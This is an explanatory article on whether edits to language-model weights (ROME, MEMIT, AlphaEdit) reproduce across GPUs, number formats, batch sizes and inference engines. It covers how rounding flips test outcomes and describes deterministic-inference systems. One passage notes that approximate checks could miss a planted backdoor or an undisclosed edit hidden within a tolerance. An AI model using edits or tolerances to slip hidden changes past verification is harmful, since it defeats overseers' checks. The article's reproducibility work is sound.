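# Reproducing model edits on different hardware and software: numerical and statistical variation

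## What a model edit is and what reproducing one means

A model edit, also called a patch, is a small, targeted change to the weights of a trained language model. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model uses to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a prompt. Researchers edit a model to change its answers to a few prompts and keep its other answers the same, without the expense of retraining it. They then run the edited model on a set of test prompts and report the percentage it passes.

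Those percentages come from a particular environment: the hardware, drivers, libraries, compiler, number formats and batch settings used to compute or test the edit. Another environment can round the same arithmetic differently, so the edited model may give slightly different probabilities or, on some prompts, a different answer. Whether that still counts as reproducing the edit depends on whether reproduction means identical bits, numbers that agree within a tolerance, or only similar success rates. Few studies have run one edit on several machines, so most of the relevant measurements come from unedited language models or other kinds of model.

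### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In one demonstration, they inserted the false fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The edited model then placed the tower in Rome and, when prompted for what is right across from it, answered St. Peter's Basilica. The second answer is more interesting because the inserted fact didn't mention the basilica.

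The method rests on a view of how the model stores facts. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a feed-forward block: two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the nonlinearity turn the model's internal state at a token into a long vector, the key $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns the key into an output vector, the value $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the running state. On this view $W$ is a memory that holds many key-value pairs at once. The tower's key arises at the last token of its name, and the matching value carries what the model retrieves about the tower, Paris included. ROME rewrites $W$ in one middle layer so that the same key retrieves something else:

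$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Here $\hat W$ is the new matrix, $k_*$ is the subject's key and $v_*$ is the value that should replace the old one. The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the old matrix's error on the new fact. The columns of $K$ are the keys of ordinary text, which $C = KK^T$ summarises. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. The factor $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily, which protects the other facts in the matrix.

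ROME inserts one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together by adding to $W$ the matrix

$$\Delta = RK_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

$K_1$ holds one key per new fact, $V_1$ holds the target values, and $R = V_1 - WK_1$ is the error on all the new facts before the edit. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^T$ over keys from ordinary text, multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ (typically 15,000) that sets how strongly the old associations count. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, whereas MEMIT minimises a squared error and so may miss the target values slightly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J. It edits them in ascending order and collects fresh keys after each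 one, so a rounding difference in layer 3 affects the keys for layer 4.

AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, adds a projection:

$$\Delta = RK_1^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P + K_1K_1^{T}P + I)^{-1}$$

$R$ and $K_1$ are as before, $K_p$ holds the keys of facts inserted in earlier rounds, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $P$ projects onto the null space of $K_0$, the matrix of keys whose values the edit should preserve. A change $\Delta$ confined to that space satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, so it preserves those values. In practice the eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^T$ are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most $10^{-2}$, which makes the preservation approximate.

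*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the three rules from a single least-squares objective with one weight on the new facts and one on the old. Letting the first weight grow without limit gives ROME's exact insertion, and doing the same with the second gives AlphaEdit's null-space restriction.

Later papers sometimes print simpler versions of these rules. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write ROME's rule with $k_*^Tk_*$ in the denominator, which amounts to setting $C$ to the identity, and replace MEMIT's $C_0$ with $\lambda I$. They then describe both methods as lacking any explicit protection for old facts, which is true only of the simplified rules. The difference matters a good deal for reproducibility because using $C$ requires estimating a large matrix from text and then inverting it, and both steps depend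 on the machine.

### Where the environment enters

An environment can affect an edit at five stages.

1. Gathering the key statistics. For ROME, Meng and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 keys in 32-bit precision. For MEMIT on the larger GPT-NeoX they collected 50,000 in 16-bit precision and stored the statistics in 32-bit.

2. Searching for the target value. No formula gives $v_*$. An optimiser adjusts a trial vector step by step until the model, with that vector substituted into the layer, predicts the new answer. ROME's search takes at most 20 steps and stops early once the loss reaches 0.05, so two machines whose losses fall just either side of that figure would stop at different steps. The search also averages over short random texts placed before the prompt, and the model itself generates those texts.

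3. Solving the matrix equation. All three rules invert a matrix or solve an equivalent system, and AlphaEdit needs a decomposition first. An eigenvalue very near the cut-off could land on one side of it in one environment and on the other side elsewhere. Rounding can also build up over a series of edits: Liu and colleagues warn that their own step-by-step method, though equal to a joint edit on paper, can drift away from it in finite precision.

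4. Storing the new weights. The program has to write the result in some number format. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) describes MEMIT runs on the model LLaMA that kept the key statistics in 32-bit precision but performed the edit in 16-bit.

5. Running the tests. Each test prompt goes through the whole edited model, with whatever batch size and libraries the tester happens to use.

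### How researchers score an edit

Most editing papers use two datasets. CounterFact, released with ROME, contains 21,919 records, each with a false fact to insert into the model. In one record, the headquarters of Gazi University changes from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also has two rephrasings of the prompt, ten prompts about other organisations in Ankara, whose answers should not change, and ten openings for free text. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset in which the facts to insert are true. A typical record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58 tank entered service, a rephrasing of that question, and a question on something unrelated.

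| Score | On CounterFact | On ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | New answer more probable than the original one, on the edit's own prompt | Requested answer is the model's top prediction |
| Generalization | The same, on rephrased prompts | The same, on a rephrased question |
| Specificity, or locality | Original answer more probable than the new one, on prompts about neighbouring subjects | Top prediction is correct on an unrelated question |
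| Fluency | Variety of word pairs and triples in generated text | Not scored |
| Consistency | Similarity of generated text to reference articles that fit the new fact | Not scored |

On CounterFact, the first three scores come from forced-choice tests, which compare the probabilities of two given answers without generating text. On ZsRE, the requested answer must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, so its margin, the gap in score over the nearest rival, is never larger than its lead over any particular token. Fluency and consistency are measured on generated text, which Meng and colleagues sampled at random from the most probable tokens in the ROME paper, so both scores depend on the random seed as well as the machine. When Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit, they came close to the published efficacy, generalization and specificity, but not to the published fluency and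 consistency on CounterFact.

Some forced-choice scores have wider margins than others. In ROME's tests of edited GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 7,500 CounterFact records, the new answer led the original by an average of 97.9 percentage points of probability on the edit's own prompt and 62.7 points on rephrased prompts. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the correct answer led by only 4.2 points. Small numerical differences between machines therefore seem more likely to affect specificity than efficacy, but the experiment did not compare machines, and these averages cannot settle the question. Two improbable answers can differ by a small amount of probability but a large ratio, and an average does not show how many items are close to a tie.

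### Recomputed and shipped edits

Someone who wants to check an edit elsewhere can do one of two things. They can run the editing procedure again in the new environment, which yields a recomputed edit. All five stages then take place on the new machine, the weights will usually differ at least in their last digits, and any difference in the scores mixes two causes: the tester has a slightly different model and has also tested it under different arithmetic. Or they can copy the finished weights of the whole edited model and test those, which is a shipped edit. Its weights are the same in both places, so only the test run can differ. (If the new machine converts the weights to a shorter number format on loading, they are no longer the same.)

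Recomputing an edit and shipping it are easy to confuse because intermediate results can be cached. ROME's code computes $C$ once and saves it. MEMIT's target vectors can also come from a cache, which on GPT-J saves about six and a half hours of computing for 10,000 edits. A team that downloads the original statistics and target vectors and repeats only the matrix solve may describe the edit as recomputed, but it has copied the results of two of the stages most affected by the machine. Reporting only that an edit "was rerun on other hardware" leaves it unclear which stages were recomputed.

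### Three levels of reproducibility

Bitwise reproducibility, the strictest standard, requires every output bit to be the same in both environments. Numerical reproducibility requires weights, logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities) or probabilities to agree within a stated tolerance. Statistical reproducibility requires success rates to agree within a stated bound after allowing for sampling error, but individual answers may differ.

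The first level guarantees the other two, provided the scoring is deterministic. The second does not guarantee the third, because a difference well inside the tolerance can change the outcome of a test item with a tiny margin. Such a change between two matched runs is a flip. Rates can also match when the numbers differ by more than the tolerance, if as many items flip from fail to pass as from pass to fail.

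The established definitions do not specify which level is meant. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine define reproducibility as consistent results from the same input data, code, computational steps and conditions of analysis, and "consistent" could mean any of the three levels. Whether the conditions of analysis include the graphics chip is also open to interpretation. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) distinguishes its terms by team and set-up: repeatability means the same team and the same set-up, reproducibility a different team with the same set-up, and replicability a different team with a different set-up. Pazienza (2026) observes in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* that this leaves no term for one team that moves its own computation to another platform, which is the situation of an editor who changes machines.

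Pazienza studied AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, so the results are not direct evidence about edited language models. They do show that reproducibility can differ widely between levels. In 18.0% of 300 predictions, moving between two generations of Google's TPU chips changed which of five candidate structures the program ranked first. But across the platform changes in the main comparison, the first-ranked structure switched between correct and incorrect in under 4% of predictions.

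A made-up example shows the same thing for an edit. Suppose a forced-choice test asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in after an edit has moved it to Rome. Machine A gives Rome a probability of 0.9312047 and Paris 0.0120331. Machine B gives Rome 0.9311985 and Paris 0.0120338. The bits differ, so the result fails the first level. It passes the second because the larger discrepancy, 0.0000062, is well within a tolerance of, say, 0.0001. Rome is far more probable than Paris on both machines, so the item counts as a pass on both and the success rate does not change. If the probabilities of Rome and Paris had been only a millionth apart, a discrepancy of the same size could have turned the pass into a fail while staying within the tolerance.

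## How rounding differences between machines change a test result

A difference of a few millionths in a probability, like the one in the Eiffel Tower example, starts when individual sums are rounded. A model with several billion weights performs billions of additions for every token, and two machines rarely do them in the same order with the same rounding. Most of the resulting differences don't affect a test score, but a few change an answer. Researchers have traced these effects in unedited language models and isolated matrix multiplications, but not in edited models.

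### Number formats and the order of addition

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a significand that holds the digits. Because the significand has a fixed length, a format can express only certain numbers, and the gap between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two.

| Format | Stored significand bits | Step just above 1 | Step between 16 and 32 |
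|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |
| TF32 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0156 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 0.0156 |
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |

BF16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, so it covers about the same range with much less precision. FP16 is more precise than BF16 but has a smaller range. On recent NVIDIA chips, TF32 speeds up the multiplication of FP32 numbers by first shortening their significands to 10 bits.

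Because computers round after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. This property, $(a+b)+c \neq a+(b+c)$, is called non-associativity. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which is past the halfway point (about 1.0039) and rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1. FP32 gives the same total for both orders here, but the FP32 total of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 varies slightly with the order.

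The sums inside a model are far longer. ROME edits the second matrix of a feed-forward layer. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, each output of such a matrix is a sum of 14,336 products.

### What differs between environments

A graphics chip (GPU) runs a small program, called a kernel, that divides a long sum among many processing units and then combines the partial totals. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, contains many kernels for the same multiplication and picks one based on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. The chosen kernel determines the order in which the numbers are added, called the reduction order.

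**GPU type.** Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, multiplied identical matrices in FP32 through cuBLAS on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. The three outputs were not all bit-identical in any of the seven test cases. Where two chips disagreed, 88–99% of the output entries differed, by at most about five millionths of the output's scale. Fixing the order of addition would not always prevent this, because the chips' tensor cores (circuits for multiplying matrices) round internally in ways that NVIDIA does not document and that differ between generations.

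**GPU count.** A model that is too large or too slow for one GPU can run on several, which each compute part of a sum and then combine their results. Going from two GPUs to four changes the order in which those parts are added, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the project page for the same study (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025).

**Batch size.** Processing more prompts at once changes the shape of the matrices, which can change the kernel used. When Cooper and colleagues computed the same matrix row in batches of 12 different sizes, cuBLAS returned different bits from the single-row result at 11 of them. Batch-invariant kernels avoid this because they are written so that a prompt's result does not depend on the other prompts in the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tests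 a small Qwen model in BF16 on text of various lengths. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of positions, and a batch of 32 changed it at none. At 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes changed anything, so a test at that length alone would have missed the effect.

**Recompilation.** Some software autotunes its kernels, which means it times several versions of each on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues did this on their three GPUs, the same version won on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single A100 changed the winner for one shape, because two almost equally fast versions swapped places in the timings. Rebuilding the software can therefore change the arithmetic even when the hardware and library versions stay the same. Often it doesn't, because many of the versions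 differ in speed but add in the same order. The separately tuned kernels still gave bit-identical results across the three GPUs on seven of the nine shapes.

**Library defaults.** Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, uses TF32 by default for FP32 inputs on recent NVIDIA chips, and the PyTorch setting that turns TF32 off does not affect Triton kernels. In the same tests, TF32 produced errors of up to 0.00076 of the output's scale, compared with 0.0000048 for true FP32. Key statistics described as 32-bit in an editing paper may therefore have been computed at TF32's lower precision, even though they were stored in 32 bits.

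The inference engine, the program that loads and runs a model, has its own kernels and settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran unedited models in FP16 on one H100, one prompt at a time, and changed only the engine. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored between 61.9% and 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Rounding cannot account for all 16.6 points, because Pape and colleagues also found that engines process logits differently by default. One engine, Ollama, produced the lowest score, and without it the spread falls to 4.9 points. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a smaller change, switching only the software that computes attention within a single engine, altered the output on 39–55% of prompts.

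Some differences that appear to come from hardware are caused by changes in the prompt. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so a test run on one GPU on Monday and another on Tuesday uses two different prompts. Cooper and colleagues found that this alone could make the outputs differ on up to 37.6% of the problems where they would otherwise have matched, so they fixed the date for all their reported runs.

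### Repeated runs on one machine

A machine that repeats a calculation with the same kernel and matrix shapes usually returns the same bits. As a control, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran each text on its own twice, and the model's highest-scoring token never changed between runs.

Results can differ between repeated runs for two reasons. First, some kernels add partial sums in whatever order the processing units finish, which can vary from run to run. Cooper and colleagues ran a kernel of this type 50 times for each of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU, and for 15 of them all 50 results were different. Second, some servers group requests as they arrive, so a prompt is processed alongside different requests on each run.

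Repeating a test on one machine does not measure variation between machines. Cooper and colleagues generated text in BF16 with three models on four benchmarks, using greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token). On any one GPU, between 0% and 25% of paired runs gave different text, depending on the model and benchmark. Across the three GPUs, the text differed on 31–100% of problems. These ranges overstate the contrast, because the comparison across GPUs counted a problem as divergent if any pair of chips disagreed under any of three seeds, while the comparison on one GPU counted each pair of runs separately. The contrast was still clear for two of the models on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where repeated runs on the same GPU always matched but all 30 problems diverged between GPUs.

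The same model can produce different outputs on closely related GPUs. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes a fine-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model run on two GPUs of the same architecture, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. With identical requests and a batch-invariant server, the output tokens differed in 58–67% of calls, but no configuration's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

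### From a shifted logit to a flipped answer

Whether a numerical difference changes an outcome depends on the margin. Suppose the winning answer leads its nearest rival by $g_A$ on machine A. On machine B the lead is

$$g_B = g_A + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the shift that comes from the different arithmetic. The answer flips if $\delta$ is negative and larger in size than $g_A$. If no logit moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the worst case is that the winner drops by $\varepsilon$ and the rival rises by $\varepsilon$, so an item whose margin exceeds $2\varepsilon$ cannot flip.

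Storing logits in BF16 can turn a small gap between two logits into a tie, or widen it. Near 20, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a logit between 20.0 and 20.125 rounds down if it is below the midpoint, 20.0625, and up if it is above. Suppose machine A computes 20.05 for Rome and 20.03 for Paris. Both round to 20.0, so the answers tie. On machine B, a different order of addition raises Rome's logit by 0.015 to 20.065, which rounds to 20.125, while Paris's still rounds to 20.0. A forced-choice test that requires Rome to be strictly more probable would record a fail on machine A and a pass on machine B. A program that generates text usually breaks a tie by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, so it might write "Paris" on machine A and "Rome" on machine B.

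Real flips follow this pattern. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared 32,640 next-token predictions from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. In FP16, 62 predictions flipped, all of them among the 4.3% of positions where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. When they repeated the comparison in three formats on one GPU, they counted 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Only one position in a thousand shifted by more than 0.375 in BF16 and by more than 0.047 in FP16, an eightfold difference that matches FP16's three extra significand bits.

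FP32 can still flip predictions, even though none of the 32,640 predictions flipped. Cooper and colleagues recorded the margins of 2.6 million generated tokens. A margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the top two tokens, measured in nats, so a margin of 0.1 nats means that the first token is about 10% more probable than the second. The typical margin was 4 to 19 nats, depending on the model, but about 1% of tokens had margins below 0.1 nats, and roughly one in 10,000 had margins below 0.001. Below 0.1 nats, the number of tokens with margins under a given threshold is proportional to that threshold. Arithmetic that is ten times more precise therefore produces about a tenth as many flips, and flips stop altogether only when the results agree exactly.

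In the same experiment, the median shift in margin between GPUs was 0.063 nats in BF16 and between 0.00002 and 0.00004 nats under LayerCast, a method that stores the weights in BF16 and computes in FP32. At the first token where two BF16 runs differed, the median margin was 0.125 nats, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

### One comparison or hundreds

A forced-choice test makes one comparison. Generating text involves a new comparison at every token, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. If a token flips with probability $p$, and flips are independent, a text of $L$ tokens diverges with probability

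$$1-(1-p)^L$$

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that changing the batch size in BF16 flipped 0.3–1.3% of tokens across five unedited models, counting tokens only until the two texts first differed. At a rate of 0.5%, a single-token answer has a one-in-200 chance of changing, but a 200-token passage has a 63% chance of changing somewhere. When Cooper and colleagues used the same calculation to predict how many problems would diverge in their own experiments, the median prediction was 1.5 times the measured rate, which is close given that the measured rates ranged from 0.08% to 100%.

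After the first flip, the two runs are continuing different texts. One might produce "the tower stands in" and the other "the tower stands near", and even exact arithmetic from that point on would not make their outputs match again.

Long answers seem to diverge more often because they contain more near-ties. Yuan and colleagues suggest that rounding errors also build up as a text gets longer. Chu and colleagues compared the attention data that a model stores for each token with that of a reference run, and found no measurable drift before the first differing token in any of the five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the discrepancy stayed flat until that token and then jumped about 40-fold.

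A forced-choice test has none of this feedback. The tester supplies both candidate answers, so both machines score the same text even when an answer is several tokens long. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) provides the closest measurement to such a test. On one GPU in BF16, moving a prompt from a batch of one to a batch of 50 changed the most probable next token on 1.0% of prompts. The most probable token changes more easily than a forced choice, because it must outscore every other token in the vocabulary rather than a single alternative.

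### Twelve configurations and four models

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these differences affect accuracy. They tested four unedited models, two reasoning and two ordinary instruction-following, in 12 configurations, which covered every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). All the runs used the vLLM engine and greedy decoding, so in exact arithmetic each model would have given the same answers in all 12. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across these configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24 and on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

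| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (instruction-following) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (instruction-following) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

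The figure of 9.15 points is a standard deviation, equal to about three problems on a test of 30. In the six A100 configurations, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16 and 13 every time in FP32. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points, or about five problems, so the number of correct answers varied more than on the 30-problem test even though the percentage varied much less.

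FP32 results varied least throughout. FP16 usually came second, but in two of the eight combinations of model and test (one for each reasoning model) it varied more than BF16. The contrast between the reasoning models and the others is harder to interpret because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer and the others only 2,048, which gave rounding differences many more chances to change a token. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also solves only about a tenth of the AIME'24 problems, so it has few correct answers that rounding could make wrong.

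The generated text changed far more often than accuracy did. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B produced at least two different texts for 99.6% of the MATH500 problems. The paper's figures for FP32 are inconsistent (2.2% in the main text and 5.8% in an appendix), but both are far lower.

Accuracy showed no clear trend with any of the three settings, which makes sense if it depends on which few problems happen to be near a tie. The probability of the chosen token varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S chips. Using four GPUs instead of two generally increased this variation on the L40S and had mixed effects on the A100.

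Yuan and colleagues also tried random sampling, where the model draws each token according to its probability. With 16 samples per AIME'24 problem, the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across the six A100 configurations. With 64 samples, the standard deviation fell to 0.37 points. It was higher in FP32 at 64 samples, at 0.74 points, so most of the remaining variation probably comes from random sampling rather than rounding.

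### What happens to token probabilities

Accuracy hides everything that happens short of a flip. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, looked at the probabilities themselves, again on unedited models in BF16. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside different neighbours, in batches of 2 to 16, on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern and the size of the variation were similar on all four chips and for models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. (This means that each chip varied about as much as the others from run to run, not that the chips agreed with one another.)

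The explanation lies in the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. With two candidates, a small shift $\delta$ in the gap between their logits changes the first one's probability $p$ by about

$$p(1-p)\,\delta$$

Cooper and colleagues found a median BF16 shift of 0.063 between GPUs. A shift of that size would change a probability of 0.5 by about 0.016 and a probability of 0.98 by only 0.0012.

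It would be a mistake to conclude that a test comparing two improbable answers is safe. Which answer wins depends on the logits, $z_a$ and $z_b$, because softmax divides both exponentials by the same total:

$$\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

Fu and colleagues found that the logits varied by similar amounts whether the probability was high, middling or close to zero. Answers with probabilities of 0.00102 and 0.00100 are therefore about as likely to swap places as answers with probabilities of 0.408 and 0.400, since the ratio is the same in both pairs. A tolerance on probabilities would treat the pairs very differently, because the first pair differs by only 0.00002 and the second by 0.008.

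The studies disagree about how batch size affects variation, but they measured different things. Fu and colleagues changed the neighbouring prompts and found that variation grew with the batch. Yuan and colleagues changed the GPU type and count at each batch size and found that variation mostly shrank as the batch grew. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared a batch with a single prompt and saw a change of just 3% between batches of 2 and 64. It is safest for a tester to keep the batch size fixed, without expecting any particular size to be more stable.

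### Which editing scores are most exposed

None of these experiments scored an edited model, so any ranking of the editing scores can only be inferred from how many comparisons each score involves and how narrow its margins are.

The generated text used to score fluency and consistency should change most often, since each passage contains many tokens. The scores may change much less, because they are averages over many passages and a passage can change its wording while keeping much the same variety of words. Both scores also depend on the random seed, so a tester would need to know how much they vary between seeds before attributing a difference between two machines to rounding.

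Among the scores that involve no generated text, specificity seems the most likely to change with rounding, because the correct answer's average lead was so narrow in the ROME experiments. Confirming this would require the margin of each item in logits. On the same prompts, ZsRE's top-prediction scores should be more likely to change than forced-choice scores. If the figure of 1.0% of prompts in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* also applies to ZsRE, about one item in a hundred might flip after a change of batch size in BF16. Flips in opposite directions would partly cancel in the final rate.

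Efficacy should be the most stable, because the editing procedure creates a wide margin. ROME's search for a target value can stop early only when the loss falls to 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the new answer. Any other answer then has a probability of at most 0.05, so the new answer leads by at least about 3 nats, nearly 50 times the median BF16 shift between GPUs. This margin isn't guaranteed for rephrased prompts, so the stability of generalization should fall between that of efficacy and specificity. The margin also isn't guaranteed if the search runs out of steps before the loss gets that low, and a change of machine would be most likely to turn an efficacy pass into a fail for those edits.

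## The view that an edited model should compute identical bits everywhere

Rounding can make an edited model's answer differ between two machines only if the machines round differently. Under the strictest view of reproducibility, they should therefore round in the same way, so that the model returns the same bits for the same prompt wherever it runs.

On this view a developer needs to run each test only once, because a model that passes a specificity test on one machine passes it on every other, however narrow the margins. The same will be true of tests that nobody has written yet. Side effects also become easier to spot. Developers look for them by comparing a model's answers to unrelated prompts before and after the edit. But a change of batch size alone can alter about 1% of next-token predictions in BF16, so a handful of changed answers could come from either the edit or rounding. Fixed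 arithmetic rules out rounding. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, rejects as "defeatism" the temptation to loosen the tolerance on a failing software test.

Outsiders can also check identical results easily. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 64-character fingerprint, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. Two teams can compare billions of numbers this way, but only if the numbers match exactly, because hashes can't be used to measure how close two results are. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that approximate checks of a training run could miss a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model), since a few training examples are enough to create one. An approximate check of an edited model might similarly miss a second, undisclosed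 edit if its effects were small enough to fit within the tolerance.

### Identical results on one type of chip

Thinking Machines Lab set out to make a prompt's result independent of the other prompts in its batch. A transformer's forward pass, which computes logits from a prompt, has three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers, and each needed its own fix.

Normalization rescales each token's internal state using the average of its squared entries. An ordinary kernel computes each token's sum on one core when the batch is large, but splits it among several cores when the batch is too small to keep them all busy. The batch-invariant version always keeps each sum on one core, even if other cores sit idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled a single kernel configuration and used it for every batch size. Attention is harder because each token's result is a sum over all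 the earlier tokens, and ordinary kernels divide those tokens into however many parts will keep the chip busy. The lab fixed the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens are always divided into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

To test the kernels, the lab asked an unedited Qwen model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding. With the ordinary kernels, the model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

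This works for one type of GPU with one version of the software; changing either can change the bits. The slowdown depends on the set-up. Generating 1,000 short texts with an eight-billion-parameter model took the lab 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the lab's work to add a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used inference engine. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that this mode reduced SGLang's throughput by 24–36% when all the requests were available at the start. They also measured a 63% loss of peak speed for the lab's matrix multiplication kernel on an H100, far more than the lab's estimate of about 20%.

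The slowdown affects every request in a batch, even if only one needs a deterministic answer. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, switching SGLang to deterministic mode for the sake of one of them cut its output from 931 tokens per second to 415. LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, managed 911 because it generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and checks it afterwards. The check has four steps:

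1. The system generates a fixed number of tokens, typically 32 to 64, alongside whatever other requests are running.
2. It processes those tokens again in a separate pass whose matrices always have the same shape, so this pass gives the same result every time.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the second pass, and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the attention data stored during the first pass with data from the second, so that rounding differences cannot carry over into later tokens.

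Mismatches were rare. When all 4,096 requests in a workload required determinism, LLM-42 discarded 10.97% of tokens in the worst of eight workloads and under 2.5% in the others. Like batch-invariant kernels, LLM-42 works on one GPU architecture at a time, and Gond and colleagues measured its speed only on H100s.

Forced-choice tests would gain little from this check because they generate no text. They need only a single pass over the prompt and the candidate answers, and LLM-42 makes that pass deterministic by not mixing it arbitrarily with other requests. Someone testing an edited model this way on one type of GPU could get much the same guarantee from ordinary kernels by keeping the software and the batches fixed.

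### Identical results across chips

Cooper and colleagues built a system called ReproFuse to remove the differences they had measured between NVIDIA's chips. It relies on IEEE 754, the floating-point standard, which specifies the exact result of a fused multiply-add by requiring the chip to compute $a \times b + c$ and round once. NVIDIA's general-purpose cores follow the standard but its tensor cores do not, so ReproFuse avoids the tensor cores. It expands BF16 weights to FP32, splits each long sum into segments based only on the sum's length, and adds the segment totals in a fixed order. Its other settings depend only on matrix shapes, not on speed tests of the local chip.

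ReproFuse replaces the linear layers, which multiply by weight matrices, including the one that ROME edits. The replaced layers gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100 in all seven test cases, but the whole model did not, because attention and normalization still used kernels that can differ between chips. The logits were identical at 98.4% of token positions between the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% when the comparison involved the H100. The remaining differences were so small that the generated text matched on every problem in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the text for one problem diverged at a token where the H100 computed an exact tie, but the final answer was the same.

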